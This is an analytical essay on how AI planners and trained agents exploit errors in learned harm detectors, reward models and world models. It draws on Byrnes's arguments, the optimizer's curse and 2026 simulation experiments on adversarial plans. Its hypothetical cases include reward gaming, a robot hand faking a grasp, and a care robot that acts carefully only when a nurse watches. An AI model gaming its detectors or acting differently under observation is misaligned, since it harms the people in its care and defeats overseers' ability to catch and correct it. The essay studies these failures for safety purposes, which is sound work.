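The critic can fail even if the detector is perfect. Suppose the care robot's world model simulates two minutes ahead, and the robot parks with its charging cable across the corridor. Nobody trips within those two minutes, so the harm detector correctly reads zero for every simulated state. Only the critic can account for the fall that is likely an hour later. If the cable has always lain along the wall, the critic has no data from which to learn that a cable across the corridor is dangerous.

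Any trained network has trouble with unfamiliar inputs, but Byrnes argues that the agent's own search makes the trouble adversarial. He imagines an AI that finds films of happy people pleasing because they happen to raise its score. It starts making its own films and, while adjusting the settings, discovers that certain textures raise the score enormously. These textures are adversarial inputs to a network inside its own objective. For the critic, he imagines an AI that can invent new technology and so has a huge range of possible actions. If the critic mistakenly gives some bizarre plan an unusually low cost, a search for low-cost plans will lead to it.

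In his best-known example, by contrast, the AI straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin until, in their delirium, they thank it for the drugs. The score model might give this top marks for company, interaction, joy and praise, and detect no pain. Byrnes doesn't say that an AI would necessarily do this, but he thinks some failure of this general kind is likely. The network's answers to all five questions may be close to a human rater's. If so, the fault is in the questions, and a more accurate detector wouldn't fix it.

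Byrnes said the problem might be less bad if the detector reads latent representations instead of video frames, but he saw no reason why it would disappear.

### What his later posts change

The argument also applies to a detector that keeps learning. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, from April 2025, Byrnes applies it to a proposal by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. They suggest that a neural network could compute the reward used to train an agent and keep adapting to users' feedback, so that people could correct its mistakes. Byrnes replies that such an agent judges a complex plan by its critic and gets the real reward only after acting. If the plan was to copy itself to another computer, the correction would come too late.

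The critic also learns nothing about costs it has never been trained on. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026), Byrnes notes that in most agents of this type, a part of the reward function that has never been triggered has no influence on what the agent currently aims for. If nobody has ever fallen near the care robot, every harm cost in its memory is close to zero, and the critic learns to predict almost no harm anywhere. LeCun's planner has some protection because the fixed harm term also scores the simulated states directly, but beyond the last simulated state it has only the critic.

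Training the critic for longer can fix some errors but introduce others, as Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025). The longer an agent's aims adjust to its reward function, the better they fit it, including its errors. If engineers stop the adjustment early, the agent keeps whatever wrong guesses it has made about new situations. The usual methods against overfitting assume that a model learns the simple, intended pattern first and the quirks later, but Byrnes doubts that the intended pattern is always simpler. "Don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require a model of what other people believe, and he expects an agent to learn the rule about getting caught first, since people react as soon as they catch it.

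*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025) gives a related example that applies to penalties in general. A penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because nothing else triggers it. Its companion post, *Reward Function Design*, calls rewards "behaviorist" if they depend only on visible behavior and the state of the world, and contrasts them with rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking. LeCun's planner is a mixed case. Its cost module scores imagined states, so an imagined fall raises h even in a corner that no camera covers. But if the robot causes a fall and never perceives it, the fall adds no harm cost to the robot's memory, so the critic learns nothing from it.

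Even an agent intelligent enough to work out what its designers meant by harm could still rank its plans by h. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), and again in the 2026 post, that reward functions are code, and a computer runs code regardless of what the programmer intended.

His claim is about very capable agents, ones that could found and run a company, and he thinks a safe way to build such agents probably exists. The claim doesn't cover today's language models, which in his view act mostly by imitating human text. The care robot is far less capable than the agents he describes, so it matters how much search it takes to find a detector's mistakes.

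### The effect of choosing the change

Suppose the harm detector takes in 10,000 numbers, multiplies each by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the products. The sum is a logit, which the function σ turns into h.

If every input moves up or down by 0.1 at random, each product changes by 0.001 in one direction or the other, and most of the changes cancel. The typical size of the total is

0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1.

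Now suppose that the direction of each change is chosen to lower the logit, so that inputs with positive weights go down and inputs with negative weights go up. Nothing cancels, and the logit falls by

0.001 × 10,000 = 10.

A fall with a logit of 5 has h = 0.993. The random changes leave h within about 0.001 of that value. The chosen changes, which are no larger for any single input, lower the logit to −5 and h to 0.007. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy used this reasoning in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) to explain why changes that people can hardly see make image classifiers fail.

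The chosen changes have 100 times the effect because 100 is the square root of the number of inputs. Random trial and error would never find them, since that would take a result 100 times the typical size. But they are easy to calculate, because each input's weight determines which way to move it. LeCun's planner uses this kind of calculation to improve its actions.

### The effect of comparing more plans

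A planner can also draw up many plans and pick the cheapest. In the doorway example, the shortcut becomes cheaper than the long way round when h is below 0.22. Suppose that each harmful plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a reading and that the plans are independent. The chance that at least one of n harmful plans gets past the detector is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

If a detector has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of misjudging each plan, the chance that it misjudges at least one is about 1 percent for 100 plans, 63 percent for 10,000 and over 99.99 percent for 100,000. If one of 10,000 plans is misjudged, a random choice would almost certainly miss it, but the planner picks it because it scores best on its objective.

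The figure of 1 in 10,000 depends heavily on how much the detector's errors vary. Moving the reading for the fall from 0.95 to 0.22 takes an error of 4.2 logits. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 logit, about one harmful plan in 79,000 has an error that large. If the standard deviation is 2 logits, it's about one in 57. Doubling the standard deviation therefore makes such plans more than a thousand times as common, and so easier for the planner to find.

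James Smith and Robert Winkler described the general effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper on decision analysis. Even if every estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. For errors that follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the chance that one error exceeds t·s is at most e^(−t²/2). Among n options, the expected number of errors that large is at most n·e^(−t²/2), which equals 1 when t = √(2 ln n). The largest error is therefore roughly

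s·√(2 ln n),

and in practice slightly less.

The amount by which the winning plan's score overstates its merit grows slowly as more plans are compared. If the real merits of the plans vary as much as the errors do, and both follow bell curves, then on average half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. Comparing more plans therefore tends to find a better plan, though its score also tends to overstate its merit by more.

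The outcome is worse when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. If the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², the largest of n errors is around √n.

| Plans compared | Largest value, bell curve (s = 1) | Largest error, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 1,000 |

If the plans' real merits follow a bell curve and the detector's errors have a heavy tail, the errors almost entirely determine which of a million plans the planner picks. On average, that plan is about as good as one picked at random.

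Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved a version of this for language models in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Developers often train a language model on a learned reward while penalizing it for moving too far from its original behavior. If the reward's errors are independent of the real value and light-tailed, as in a bell curve, relaxing that penalty lets real value rise without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some models earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. Kwa and his coauthors measured existing reward models and found errors that looked light-tailed, but they warned that future rewards might be different.

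The care robot's detector can't have heavy-tailed errors in this sense, because h stays between 0 and 1. In the formula C = delay + 10h, the planner can never gain more from an error than the equivalent of ten minutes of delay, although the injury can be as serious as any other. Using the logit instead of h would remove this limit.

### Whether the planner can reach the errors

The argument has four premises: the detector makes errors, the planner's actions can reach them, exploiting one scores better than the best honest plan, and nothing else catches the plan in time.

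Learned detectors make errors, and search can find them. Byrnes cites images that Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka made in 2015 by searching for whatever maximized an image classifier's output. The images are bizarre even with a rule that neighboring pixels must be similar. Without the rule, he says, they look like random static. A detector that reads latent representations may have fewer inputs, which would give search less room to find errors. With 400 inputs, chosen changes have 20 times the effect of random ones, compared with 100 times for 10,000 inputs.

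But the care robot can't make a corridor look like random static, because it can only move its motors, whereas the researchers could change every pixel. Suppose a plan has k motor commands, each of which pushes the detector's 10,000 inputs in its own random direction. For the same overall size of change, the planner can lower the logit by at most about 10 × √(k/10,000). With 100 commands, that is 1 logit. Lowering it by the 4.2 logits that make the shortcut worthwhile would take nearly 1,800 commands, which a robot with ten motors would issue over 180 steps. These numbers are only illustrative, because real effects aren't random and pushing somebody changes a scene by far more than 0.1 per input. But they suggest that longer and more detailed plans give a planner more opportunity to fool the detector. A robot that can use a screen has even more opportunity, because editing software gives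 control over every pixel, which makes Byrnes's film example plausible.

The planner scores predicted states, and a prediction may be wrong, so the planner can also choose a plan for an outcome that its motors could never produce. Suppose the world model has seen few collisions and predicts that the robot passes through the woman in the doorway and leaves her standing. The detector correctly reads 0.02 for that state, but the state is impossible. In the case that Byrnes is mainly concerned with, the world model correctly predicts that she falls, and the detector wrongly reads only 0.1. The woman falls in both cases, but the engineer has to fix the world model in the first and the detector in the second. Training the detector on more falls doesn't help if the world model predicts no fall.

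A planner can also exploit both errors together. It may find an action sequence for which the world model outputs a list of numbers that describes no possible scene. The detector still turns these numbers into a reading, but its training data included nothing close to them, so the reading may be meaninglessly low. This can happen even when nothing in the real corridor looks strange.

### Whether real planners search hard enough

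Many planners compare a few hundred plans before each move instead of a hundred thousand, and the plans are often variations on each other. If 10,000 plans consist of 100 versions each of 100 distinct plans, and the detector makes the same errors on every version of a plan, the chance that it misjudges at least one falls from 63 percent back to about 1 percent.

This is a good objection to applying the arithmetic to a single decision, but the risk adds up over many decisions. A robot that considers 100 independent harmful plans five times a day considers 10,000 in twenty days, which brings the chance of at least one misjudged plan back to 63 percent. Gradient-based search also finds errors that random sampling never would. And because LeCun's reactive policy learns by imitating past plans, the robot could keep repeating a mistake that its planner found once, without searching again. Researchers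 have begun to measure in simulation how often real planners find such errors.

Byrnes considers a broader version of the objection, that agents trained with rewards don't literally maximize them. He replies that an agent can be a poor optimizer and still have no concern for people. This is true, but it answers a different worry. An indifferent robot with a good detector and a weak planner may still take the long way round every time, because it never finds a shortcut that the detector misjudges. The case for expecting harm from such a robot has to rest on how often its search finds errors. (Alex Turner draws another conclusion, that agents shouldn't optimize a detector's output at all.)

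### Whether an error beats the best honest plan

A harm penalty differs from most of the drives in Byrnes's reconstruction because an ordinary harmless plan already satisfies it. In an empty corridor, the care robot's detector outputs 0.02, which adds a penalty of 0.2. Fooling the detector completely would save the equivalent of 12 seconds, so there is little pressure to find its errors.

Suppose the designers also reward the robot for the joy of the residents, by subtracting 10j from the cost, where j is the output of a joy detector. The detector reads 0.6 for a contented resident. A trick that raises the reading to 1.0 is worth four minutes on every trip, even when nothing stands in the robot's way. Rewarding company, interaction and praise would create the same pressure in Byrnes's version, since people are rarely as joyful or as full of praise as the detector can register.

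The difference comes from how far an ordinary honest plan's score is from the best possible score. Calling one term a penalty and the other a reward doesn't matter, because adding 10(1 − j) to the cost would rank the plans exactly as subtracting 10j does.

With a harm penalty, search favors detector errors where the task and the penalty conflict. In the doorway, the best plan that doesn't exploit a detector error has an objective value of 3.2 (lower is better), and a push that the detector scores as 0 has a value of 1, so the error gains the robot 2.2. Such conflicts are common because almost any job can be done faster in a way that hurts somebody, and the faster way saves more when the task is more demanding. A designer could reduce the conflict by giving the robot generous deadlines, so that it gains little by hurrying.

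Sometimes no honest plan can avoid a penalty. Byrnes mentions a program that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Nearly everyone who keeps playing Tetris loses eventually, so playing well usually only delays a penalty for losing. LeCun's drive to find human pain unpleasant has this problem in a care home, where some residents are in pain whatever the robot does. If the detector gives a resident with arthritis a reading of 0.30 whenever the robot is in her room, then an approach that lowers the reading to 0.05 is worth 2.5 minutes of delay. The approach might relieve her pain or only make her look comfortable to the detector, and the planner has no way to distinguish the two.

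A designer could avoid some of this by penalizing only harm that the robot causes. The detector's ordinary reading would then return to almost zero, but the detector would have to identify what caused an injury as well as the injury itself, which is harder to learn from recordings.

### Whether something else catches the plan

The robot's other safeguards may stop a plan that gets past the detector. For example, a limit on contact force would stop a hard push. The robot also takes new sensor data and replans after each movement or two, so if the woman starts to topple, the detector may recognize it from the new images and the robot can stop. This could prevent some injuries, but it may come too late if she is already losing her balance.

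New sensor data also reveal impossible predictions. If the world model predicted that the woman would stay on her feet and the next image shows her on the floor, the prediction error is large, and an engineer or the robot itself can act on it. But if the world model predicted the fall and the detector misjudged it, the prediction error stays small, and the failure goes unnoticed until somebody finds the woman.

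An engineer could also penalize plans that lead to unfamiliar situations, where the detector is less reliable. Byrnes thinks this idea may have some merit, but he expects the penalty to make an agent worse at finding new solutions, which is the reason people want agents that search. He predicts that disappointed developers would keep lowering the penalty until the problem came back. This drawback seems much smaller for a care robot, which doesn't need to be inventive.

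The most common safeguard today is for people to notice bad behavior and fix it. Byrnes describes this in the 2025 post on Silver and Sutton as a cycle of training an agent, watching what it does, switching it off and changing the reward or the training environment. He thinks this works well for current systems and will keep working for a while. In one of his examples, a student used evolutionary search to create a program that won tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board by choosing squares so far away that its opponent crashed. The program couldn't affect anything outside the game, so such a mistake is easy to find and correct.

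Byrnes expects the cycle to fail once an agent is good enough at planning to treat people's interventions as one more obstacle. The care robot's formula shows how this could happen without malice. Suppose the detector reads 0.1 for a push, and a nurse who sees the push switches the robot off for half an hour. If the world model can predict this, a push in front of a nurse costs 31 + 1 = 32, a push in an empty corridor costs 1 + 1 = 2, and the long way round costs 3.2. The robot therefore takes the long way when a nurse is watching and pushes past when nobody is, so the staff see only careful behavior. A robot that couldn't predict the nurse's response would push past in front of her too, and she would report it the same day.

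## Experiments on planners that search through a learned world model

If search tends to find a model's mistakes, a planner that searches for longer should sometimes end up with a worse plan. In 2026, several groups of robotics researchers tested this in simulation, where they could carry out any plan and compare the result with the world model's prediction. Their planners were much like the one LeCun describes. The simulated robots had to reach a goal, and the cost was usually the distance, in latent space, between the predicted outcome and an image of the goal. Such a cost contains no harm detector, so these experiments mostly show what planners do with a world model's errors.

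### The two common planners

The cross-entropy method (CEM) finds a plan by repeated sampling. A typical version has four steps.

1. Sample. Draw 300 action sequences at random from a bell curve, which has a mean and a spread for every action in the plan.
2. Predict. Run each sequence through the world model.
3. Rank. Compute each sequence's cost from its predicted outcome.
4. Resample. Keep the 30 cheapest sequences, take their mean and spread as the new bell curve, and start again.

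After 30 rounds, the planner has scored 9,000 sequences, and it returns the mean of the last bell curve as its plan. Suppose a plan is a single number, the distance to roll forward, and the goal is 4 meters away. The first round draws 0, 1, 3 and 6 meters, with squared errors of 16, 9, 1 and 4. The draws of 3 and 6 have the lowest errors, so the second round samples around their mean, 4.5 meters.

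Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples sequences around a current plan, but it averages all of them instead of discarding most. Each sequence gets a weight proportional to e^(−c/λ), where c is its cost and λ is a setting the engineer chooses. For three sequences with costs of 1, 2 and 3, and λ = 1, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At λ = 0.1, the lowest-cost sequence gets over 99.99 percent of the weight.

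Both methods move toward sequences with a low predicted cost. The predicted cost may be low because the plan is good or because the model underestimates the true cost, and neither method distinguishes the two cases.

### An early case

Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, described planning with a learned model as "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". They simulated a chemical reactor with three valves and trained a network on about half a million steps of its operation. A planner then used 10,000 rounds of gradient-based search to find valve settings that would raise production quickly. When they ran the plan, the valves changed abruptly, the process departed from the model's prediction, and the pressure exceeded its safety limit. The reactor has only ten measurements and the training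 data were plentiful, so neither complexity nor a lack of data explains the failure.

Their second case was a simulated two-legged runner called Half-cheetah. Over the rounds of planning, the model's predicted reward for the plan stayed high while the true reward fell. The effect was strong with gradient-based search and weaker with CEM, and didn't appear in a simpler task with only one control. When the planner could replan after every action, CEM earned an average return of 10,955, but gradient-based search failed completely because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. Boney and colleagues then penalized plans that looked unlike past experience, and both methods reached about 13,000.

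This matters for LeCun's design, whose planner uses gradients wherever it can. But later results are less one-sided. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners on a simulated navigation task with safety constraints. Every planner's predicted return was about 2 higher than the return it received, partly because the value estimate was trained in a way that makes it optimistic for any planner. The paper found no evidence that combining gradient-based optimization with MPPI exploited the model more than sampling did.

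### Longer searches and worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often a planner finds a working plan and then replaces it with one that fails, in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* They used three released world models: DINO-WM, LeWorldModel (LeWM) and JEPA-WM. LeCun coauthored the papers that introduced all three. They first used the Wall and TwoRoom tasks, where an agent has to get through a door into another room, and Cube, where a robot arm has to move a cube. They later added PushT (pushing a T-shaped block into place), PointMaze (steering through a maze) and Reacher (positioning a two-jointed arm).

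Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails in the simulator. To test a planner, they run it once on each problem and carry out its current plan after every round. If the plan after round 10 reaches the goal but the plan after round 30 doesn't, the planner has lost that problem. The adversarial rate is the number of lost problems divided by the number the planner solved after at least one round.

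| World model and task | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
| LeWM, Reacher | 47% (64 of 137) | not tested |
| LeWM, Cube | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
| LeWM, PushT | 8% (15 of 178) | not tested |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | 6% (3 of 48) | not tested |
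| DINO-WM, PushT | 0% (0 of 46) | not tested |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | 0% (0 of 50) | not tested |

The decline is clearest on Wall with DINO-WM and CEM. The plans solved 56 percent of the 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, even as the predicted cost kept falling. In one example, the model predicts that the agent reaches the goal, but in the simulator the agent ends up on the wrong side of the wall.

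The adversarial rate can make a planner look worse than it is, because it counts every problem the planner solved even briefly. A plan that hovers at the edge of the goal area will succeed in some rounds and fail in others. On Cube, CEM's adversarial rate was 16 percent, but its success fell only from 68 percent at its best round to 64 percent at the end. Tian and colleagues point out that the failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the successful one whenever they could compare the two. But CEM lowers the predicted cost in almost every round, so this would often happen with a hovering plan too. On Wall, the drop from 56 to 39 percent is too large for hovering to explain.

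### Clipping the actions

Some of the failing plans used larger actions than any in the training data. To prevent this, Tian and colleagues tried clipping each sampled action to the range seen in training. They planned with CEM, using DINO-WM on Wall and LeWM on the other two tasks. The planner ran for 30 rounds and the robot carried out its final plan without replanning.

| Task | Adversarial rate, unclipped | Adversarial rate, clipped | Success, unclipped | Success, clipped |
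|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 52% | 37% | 39% | 52% |
| Cube | 16% | 16% | 64% | 61% |
| TwoRoom | 7% | 1% | 77% | 70% |

Clipping helped on Wall but didn't change the adversarial rate on Cube, because only 3 percent of the actions there were out of range. The failing plans on Cube combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. On TwoRoom, clipping almost eliminated the lost problems but also lowered success, so it must have kept the planner from solving some problems at all.

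The world model's predictions don't reveal which plans will fail either. The predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones with an AUC of only 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, where 0.5 is chance. A measure of how unfamiliar the predicted final state was did no better. On Wall, the planner found adversarial plans that the model predicted would succeed, and all but one of their predicted final states were as close to the training data as a real image would be.

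On Wall, the cause was an error in the data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. The model learned both and underestimated how far an action would move the agent, so the planner chose actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model further, the adversarial rate fell from 52 to 5 percent and success rose from 39 to 82 percent.

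The highest CEM rate in the table is therefore partly due to one faulty dataset and is not typical of world models. But the planner found the fault even though the model's error on held-out data had looked normal. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) gives a general reason for this. A planner uses the model on states that its candidate actions would reach, and these are often unlike the data used to measure the model's error. In the paper's experiments, one-step prediction error had almost no correlation with success at the task.

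### The round-trip check

In *ACID*, Seo, Kim and Kwak (2026) had already proposed a way to catch such plans without retraining the world model. They train a second network, an inverse-dynamics model, to infer the action that leads from one state to the next. If a plan's predicted states are realistic results of its actions, the network should recover those actions from the states. The planner adds any mismatch as a penalty when it scores the plan. With LeWM, this raised the success rate from 70 to 74 percent on Cube, from 76 to 88 percent on Reacher and from 96 to 100 percent on PushT.

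The models that Tian and colleagues tested predict only one state for every five actions, and many sequences of actions lead to the same state. Moves of 2, 0, 1, 1 and 0 meters end in the same place as moves of 0, 1, 1, 0 and 2. Only the sum, 4 meters, can be worked out from the start and end states, so the round-trip check compares sums instead of single actions. On TwoRoom, a network could predict the sums almost perfectly but did no better on the individual actions than guessing their average.

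For a plan with predicted cost ĉ, the planner now minimizes

ĉ + β · (sd(ĉ) / sd(r)) · r,

where r is the average squared mismatch over the plan and sd is the standard deviation over the candidates in the current round. The ratio puts the two terms on the same scale, and Tian and colleagues chose β on separate problems. Suppose one block of actions adds up to 10 meters, but the predicted states show the robot only 5 meters further on. The network reads back 5, and the squared mismatch for that block is 25.

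The check only has to penalize bad plans more than good ones often enough to change the ranking; it doesn't have to identify each bad plan. On Wall with CEM alone, 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs after 10 rounds, but only 44 percent did after 20. With the check, 80 percent still carried over after 20 rounds.

| Task, with CEM | One plan | One plan, with check | Replanning | Replanning, with check |
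|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 39% | 76% | 88% | 89% |
| Cube | 64% | 79% | 70% | 81% |
| TwoRoom | 77% | 81% | 85% | 87% |

The check lowered CEM's adversarial rate on Wall from 52 to 10 percent. On the same task, it raised the success rate of MPPI with JEPA-WM from 56 to 94 percent. With CEM on Wall, penalizing plans on which several world models disagreed gave only 61 percent success, and stopping the search at its best round gave 56 percent. The check added at most 3.1 percent to planning time.

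Replanning makes the problem much smaller on Wall, where the usual procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and a second plan can make up for a bad first one. That is how CEM alone reached 88 percent. On Cube, replanning left more of the damage in place. The care robot in the doorway can't rely on a second try, because it can't undo a fall.

The check can also lower the success rate. On six combinations with low adversarial rates, it brought no significant gain, and with JEPA-WM on PushT, success fell from 67 to 52 percent. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend testing a planner first and adding the check only where the adversarial rate is high. The test requires carrying out the plan from every round, including bad plans, which is easy in a simulator but unacceptable around residents.

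### How much search is too much

In *ACID*, more search mostly helped. With replanning, increasing the number of sampled sequences per round from 30 to 300 raised LeWM's success on Reacher from 68 to 76 percent. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found a much larger gain on PushT when the planner planned only once. In *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026), more rounds of search helped when the planner aimed at a nearby target. When it aimed straight at a distant goal, success on Cube and PushT from ordinary starting positions stayed at or below 7 percent, however long it searched.

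Other planners needed less search than they normally use, sometimes much less. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest search that kept success within a set tolerance of what the full search achieved. LeWM needed 13.3 percent of the full search on Cube but 80 percent on Reacher.

| Setting | Less search | More search | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, one plan | 30 rounds: 39% | 60 rounds: 28% | Tian and colleagues |
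| DINO-WM, Wall, one plan | 300 sequences per round: 39% | 900 per round: 45% | Tian and colleagues |
| PushT, one plan | small search: 12.5% | 9,000 sequences: 67.4% | *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* |
| Cube, nearby learned target | 1 round: 11.7% | 30 rounds: 62.5% | *Aim Short to Reach Far* |
| LeWM, Cube, replanning | 13.3% of full search: 74% | full search: 71% | Li and colleagues |

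Two of these differences, on Wall with more sequences and on Cube with the full search, are small enough to be noise. On Wall, extra rounds seem to do more damage than extra sequences, probably because each round starts from the best-scoring sequences of the last, which concentrates the search around any error it has found.

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why more search can help in one task and not another. For each failure, it compares the predicted cost of a plan known to work with the predicted cost of every plan the planner tried. If the known plan has the lowest cost, the planner failed because it didn't search enough. Otherwise, the predicted cost ranked a bad plan at least as well as a good one, and searching more is unlikely to help. On PushT, 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM came from too little search. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as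 opening a door, the known plan never had a lower cost than the planner's candidates.

The reason was the world model. When Jia and colleagues computed the cost from images of the real outcomes on Metaworld, it separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.94, but the AUC was only 0.54 when they used the model's predictions of those outcomes. They then took recorded demonstrations that started and ended in similar positions. Averaging 30 of them, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87.

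They also derived a bound on the damage. If the prediction errors have a typical size s and the planner compares N fixed candidates, the plan it picks is on average worse than the best candidate by at most 2s√(2 ln N). The bound grows with N in the same way as the largest error in the optimizer's curse. It assumes that the errors are light-tailed and independent of the plans' real costs. CEM doesn't meet the fixed-candidate condition, because it chooses new candidates based on the scores of earlier ones.

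They found that 19 of 25 failures on Wall came from too little search. This seems to conflict with the results of Tian and colleagues, but both can be true of the same planner. It may drop a working plan for a failing one with a lower predicted cost, and never try another working plan whose predicted cost is lower still. Searching longer would help only if the planner reached that second working plan before its search converged near the failing one.

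Where the search starts therefore matters, as well as how long it runs. In *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026), a CEM search on PushT found a plan with a lower latent cost than an expert's, 4.40 against 4.75, but the plan's largest action grew to 2.32 times the expert's. The paper's method, LEAP, starts from a plan proposed by a network trained on demonstrations and improves it with gradients. Another network translates the predicted final state into a numerical description of the scene, and this description also has to match the goal. Average success over four tasks rose from 77.5 percent with CEM to 94.8 percent with LEAP.

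Most of that gain seems to come from parts of the system other than the second description, including the demonstrations, the gradient-based search and a limit on the size of the actions. In a smaller trial, CEM averaged 77 percent, LEAP with only the latent distance averaged 91, and the full method averaged 96.5, so those other parts account for about 14 of the 19.5 points. Gradient-based search can evidently work well when it starts near familiar behavior and stops after a few steps.

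### Replacing the goal with a harm detector

For a fixed objective, the most worrying of these numbers is the drop from 0.94 to 0.54. Engineers would normally test a harm detector on recordings of real falls, where it might do very well. In LeCun's planner, its input would be predicted states, and it could do little better than chance on those. Engineers would have to test it on predicted states as well, including ones that a search had selected.

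The experiments provide much less evidence about a detector that misjudges an accurate prediction. The latent distance isn't a model of a concept that people labeled, and on Metaworld it worked well on real outcomes. The closest evidence of a bad score with a good model is in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026). The paper replaced the world model with the real simulator, which predicts every outcome exactly, and let the planner look five steps ahead. Success fell from 92 to 41 percent when the target was twenty steps away instead of five. A good plan may first have to move away from the target, for example to position a gripper, and a short look ahead gives such a plan a poor score. This experiment therefore shows a failure to recognize good plans, not the more dangerous failure in a harm detector, which is approving bad ones.

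The round-trip check would be little help against that failure. If the world model correctly predicts that the robot pushes past the woman and she falls, the predicted states match the robot's actions and r is small, whatever the harm detector outputs. The check might also miss a prediction in which the robot moves correctly but the woman wrongly stays on her feet, since the robot's movement alone could be enough to recover its actions. Seo and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes two consecutive states determine the action between them, which is less true when something other than the robot changes the scene. Residents moving around a care home would change the scene in this way throughout the day.

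The 52 percent on Wall also doesn't estimate the chance that a care robot will fool its harm detector. On Wall, the agent always starts away from the goal, so the quantity the planner minimizes always starts large, and any prediction error that lowers it makes a plan score better. The Wall result is therefore a better guide to the doorway than to an empty corridor, where the harm term is already close to zero.

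## What happens when models are trained against learned reward models and detectors

Robotics experiments offer little evidence about detectors that misjudge an accurate description of a scene, but language model training offers more. For years, developers have trained language models on the scores of a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like an answer, and researchers have recently tried the same with detectors of harm, toxicity and lies. In each case, a network learned a concept from labeled examples, and an optimizer then adjusted the language model to get better scores from that network.

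### How training differs from search

Suppose the care robot learns by trial and error instead of planning. It practices 100,000 trips in a simulator, and after each trip a reinforcement learning algorithm computes C = delay + 10h and makes the trip's actions more likely if C was low. If the robot happens to push past the woman at an angle for which h is 0.1, C is 2.0, compared with 3.2 for the long way round, so the algorithm makes the push a little more likely. The robot then tries the push more often and gets the same low C, which makes the push more likely still. After training, the robot pushes past her out of habit, exploiting the detector's mistake without having to search for it.

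A planner would exploit the same false negative, but it has to find the error again at each doorway by comparing as many plans as time allows. Training can search for the error across all the robot's practice trips, and the robot retains what it learns.

If a detector is a probe on a network's own activations, training changes the network's weights and can therefore change the probe's input while the behavior stays the same. A planner can't do this, because it only chooses actions and so can only change the scene that the detector evaluates. If the harm reading falls during training, the model may have stopped doing harm, switched to a kind of harm that the detector misses, or kept doing the same harm with activations that the probe no longer recognizes. Researchers need a measure of harm that doesn't come from the detector to tell these cases apart.

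### A robot hand that only seemed to grasp

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and video game players on a reward that a network had learned from people's choices. A person watches two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. The network assigns a reward to every moment of a clip. If r₁ and r₂ are the totals for the two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

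P = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

For totals of 2 and 1, the predicted chance is 73 percent. Training adjusts the network until the predicted chances match the choices people made, while the agent learns to earn as much predicted reward as it can. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as ones trained on the real reward.

People compared clips throughout the agent's training. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the network captured only part of the real reward, because the agent's later behavior was unlike anything in the early clips. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and their rallies repeated one sequence endlessly. A fixed objective module inherently has this handicap, because its designers must finish the detector before they see how the trained agent behaves.

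OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known failure, which happened despite continued feedback. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people comparing the clips approved, so training reinforced the behavior. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

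The reward model correctly predicted the choices of people who were wrong about the hand. A harm detector can learn people's mistakes in the same way. If the people labeling the recordings can't see from the camera's angle that the robot has trapped a resident's fingers, the detector learns that such scenes are harmless.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much optimization a reward model can withstand. This requires knowing the true value of many answers, and asking people is expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the true values. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher. The researchers then trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these labels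 and optimized a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

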